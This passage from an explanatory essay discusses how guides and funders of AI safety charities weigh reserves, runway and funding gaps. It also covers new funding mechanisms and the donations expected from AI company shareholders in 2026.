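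Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has helped SFF choose its grants, is more optimistic about small, unknown projects. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he argues that the best places to give are the ones a donor knows about firsthand. He calls supporting a project "a great trade" if large funders have passed it over only because they don't know it exists. This is compatible with what Larks wrote, because some donors already have firsthand knowledge that a published review cannot give to strangers.

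Several people asked Larks to reconsider or regretted the decision. Nuño Sempere suggested hiring a research assistant, and thought the reviews could now do the most good by changing the minds of Open Philanthropy and FTX. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making many more decisions about money, but recognized that Larks' time had become more valuable too. Under the copy in *Larks's Shortform* on LessWrong, one reader said they had never cared about the donation advice and used the reviews to catch up on research. Another offered to take over.

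Sempere's suggestion would have changed the purpose of the runway figures. A small donor can take an organization's runway as given, but a foundation that pays for most of the organization's budget largely determines its runway. To that foundation, a low figure may only mean that its own next grant is due.

### What other guides report

Later guides to AI safety donations tend to cover organizations' finances less systematically than Larks did. The table compares Larks' last edition with the guides by Mowshowitz and Dickens and with two evaluators outside the field, GiveWell and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which checks American charities against a list of standards.

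| Guide | What it reports | Limit on reserves | How this affects its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2021 | Budget, reserves, runway | About 18 months | Can decide between similar organizations |
| Mowshowitz, 2025 | Size of the funding gap | None stated | Shows how large a gift an organization could use |
| Dickens, 2024 | A budget, endowment or past grants, where known | None stated | Passes over organizations with plenty of money |
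| GiveWell | Room for more funding | None, but subtracts reserves from need | Helps set the size of a grant |
| BBB Wise Giving Alliance | Unrestricted assets and yearly spending | Three years | A charity over the limit fails one standard |

Mowshowitz sorts organizations by how much more money they need. "Low" means less than about $250,000 would probably be enough, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means the organization could probably use more than that. A funding gap is more informative than runway in one respect, because it can account for expected grants. The institute in the example has six months of runway whether or not the foundation is about to give it $500,000, but with the grant it can pay for the year.

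The funding gap affects the timing of a donation more than it affects Mowshowitz's opinion of the work. Mowshowitz listed the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, with high confidence even though it needed no money in 2025. Mowshowitz's favorite organization, Lightcone, needed about $3 million a year, and Mowshowitz hoped donors would also pay off the mortgage on its conference venue to give it a buffer. Larks discounted this kind of appeal once a charity had much more than eighteen months of reserves. Mowshowitz disclosed a conflict of interest as a board member of Lightcone's former parent organization.

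Mowshowitz also objects to asking only what the next dollar will do, because donors who think this way reward charities for putting their best work at risk and punish those that run on little money or protect their core activities. Like Larks in 2018, Mowshowitz thinks that acting as a donor of last resort is unfair to other donors, and calls this "defecting", a term from game theory. Mowshowitz therefore tells donors not to worry much about modest overfunding, which at least frees staff from fundraising. This is a good argument against waiting for emergencies but a much weaker one for giving to a charity with five years of reserves, and Mowshowitz's own label for the AI Futures Project was "None Right Now".

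Dickens looked at 28 organizations for an hour or two each and used whatever financial information turned up. The Future of Life Institute had a $400 million endowment, so Dickens saw no need to donate to it. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, had limited runway and wanted to hire, and it made Dickens' top five. The Center for AI Policy, which was well short of its $1.6 million budget for 2025, also made the top five.

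As a rule of thumb, Dickens also avoided organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded, because of a low opinion of Open Philanthropy's judgment on AI policy rather than because of the organizations' wealth. One commenter found it bizarre to hold a funder's approval against a charity, and another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had just recommended a grant to Palisade. Dickens replied that Open Philanthropy's support was only weak to moderate evidence and stopped mattering once one had looked at an organization's work.

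A year later, Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns, partly because it was small and no grantmaker supported it. Larks had warned that donors who disagree with large funders are often wrong. The head of another organization on Dickens' 2024 list had argued that PauseAI US did more harm than good, and donors could not resolve that dispute by looking at how little money it had.

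Neither Mowshowitz nor Dickens credits Larks when explaining how they chose. Their concern with money doesn't show that Larks influenced them, since anyone choosing a charity might wonder whether it needs the donation.

Some donors leave these checks to a grantmaker. On Manifund, a website where projects apply for funding in public, the grantmaker Ryan Kidd asked one applicant how much money it had and how long its runway was. Kidd also funded only part of a project, to leave room for other donors and because of a conflict of interest. In a comment on *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Manifund recommended its grantmakers mainly to donors who trust them or want to fund new projects rather than established charities. Runway is less useful for comparing new projects, because nearly all of them start with almost none.

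Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, mostly steers donors toward funds run by experts. One option for small donors is Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Its staff look into organizations' budgets and the chance that someone else will fund them. Donors still have to decide whose advice to trust. In 2024 Dickens found that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was the only grantmaker with current recommendations on AI policy, but three of its seven picks were Dickens' least favorite organizations.

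GiveWell estimates how much a charity could spend well over a few years, then subtracts the money the charity has and the money it expects from others. If a charity could use $10 million, holds $3 million and expects $4 million, it has room for $3 million more. This estimate is easier to make for a program that can use extra money to buy mosquito nets than for an institute that must find another good researcher. GiveWell also limits its own savings through an "excess assets" policy, under which it sets aside unrestricted money above a certain level for grants to other charities.

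The BBB Wise Giving Alliance published its standards in 2003 for a different purpose, to catch charities that hoard donations. It allowed unrestricted assets of up to three times the past year's spending or the current year's budget, whichever was higher. This three-year limit is twice Larks' eighteen months and excludes restricted funds. MIRI had $30 million at the end of 2021, about four times its spending that year, so it would have exceeded even this limit if all the money was unrestricted.

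Mowshowitz did not have time to update the guide for 2026. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) instead carries an appeal from Balsa Research, Mowshowitz's own shipping-law nonprofit. Balsa could continue much as it is with $250,000, and could use $650,000 over the next twelve months. Most of the difference would pay for two analysts at $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at $80,000. AI safety organizations could copy this format, which shows donors what the next gift would buy. A donor would still have to ask how much of the first $250,000 Balsa already has.

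### Who pays first

If each funder hopes that another will pay, a project they all want may get nothing. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Lightcone launched in 2026, tries to solve this by splitting the cost. When two funders want the same project, each pays in proportion to what it is giving away in that round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $450,000 of a $500,000 project and the second pays $50,000.

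Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that funders or their advisers draw a curve for each organization, showing how much they value each additional dollar. The funders then take turns paying for whatever they value most among the remaining options. The platform has no threshold for reserves, but an evaluator can account for them in the curve. For a group with two months of money left, the evaluator can give a high value to the first $200,000 and a lower value to the next $200,000. The curve might start low for a group with three years of reserves.

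Only people who give at least $100,000 a year can join as funders. Funging remains a problem for smaller donors, because supporting a project before a round begins may reduce what the platform's funders need to give. Smaller donors can wait for the results and look for good projects that still need money.

### The funders of late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, remains a major funder, mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that its grants include $36 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The newer sources of funding are the OpenAI Foundation and shareholders in AI companies.

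Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce the risks of AI "profoundly underfunded". A year later, much more money was expected. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes Nan Ransohoff's rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give an additional $37 billion a year. That is about a thousand times the Redwood grant, although much of it will presumably go to other causes.

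Little of this wealth seems to have reached the groups that organize ordinary citizens. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) describes these groups as very underfunded and argues that money would help if it came within weeks, not months. Gates adds that being always short of money can make a charity too cautious to take opportunities.

So far, expected donations have changed advice about what to fund more clearly than they have changed advice about reserves. In 2025, for example, Mowshowitz still gave low priority to training new people for the field, but thought the expected donations made it more attractive.

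Runway should matter more when new donors may arrive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that new donors start funding an organization within six months, and a 25% chance that they take between six months and a year. If the organization has six months of money, a gift that pays for another six months keeps it open in that 25% of cases. If it has two years of money, the same gift can affect its survival only if the new donors take more than two years, and the chance of that is at most 15%.

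The new donors could also become poorer all at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, put the chance at 10%, but that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money invested in AI, so a crash could hurt the old funders as well as the new ones. Another person suggested that this might not matter much, because donations may be worth far less in a world where AI has stalled. The organizations would still have salaries to pay, though, and a pledge of AI company shares could prove as unreliable as FTX's pledges did.
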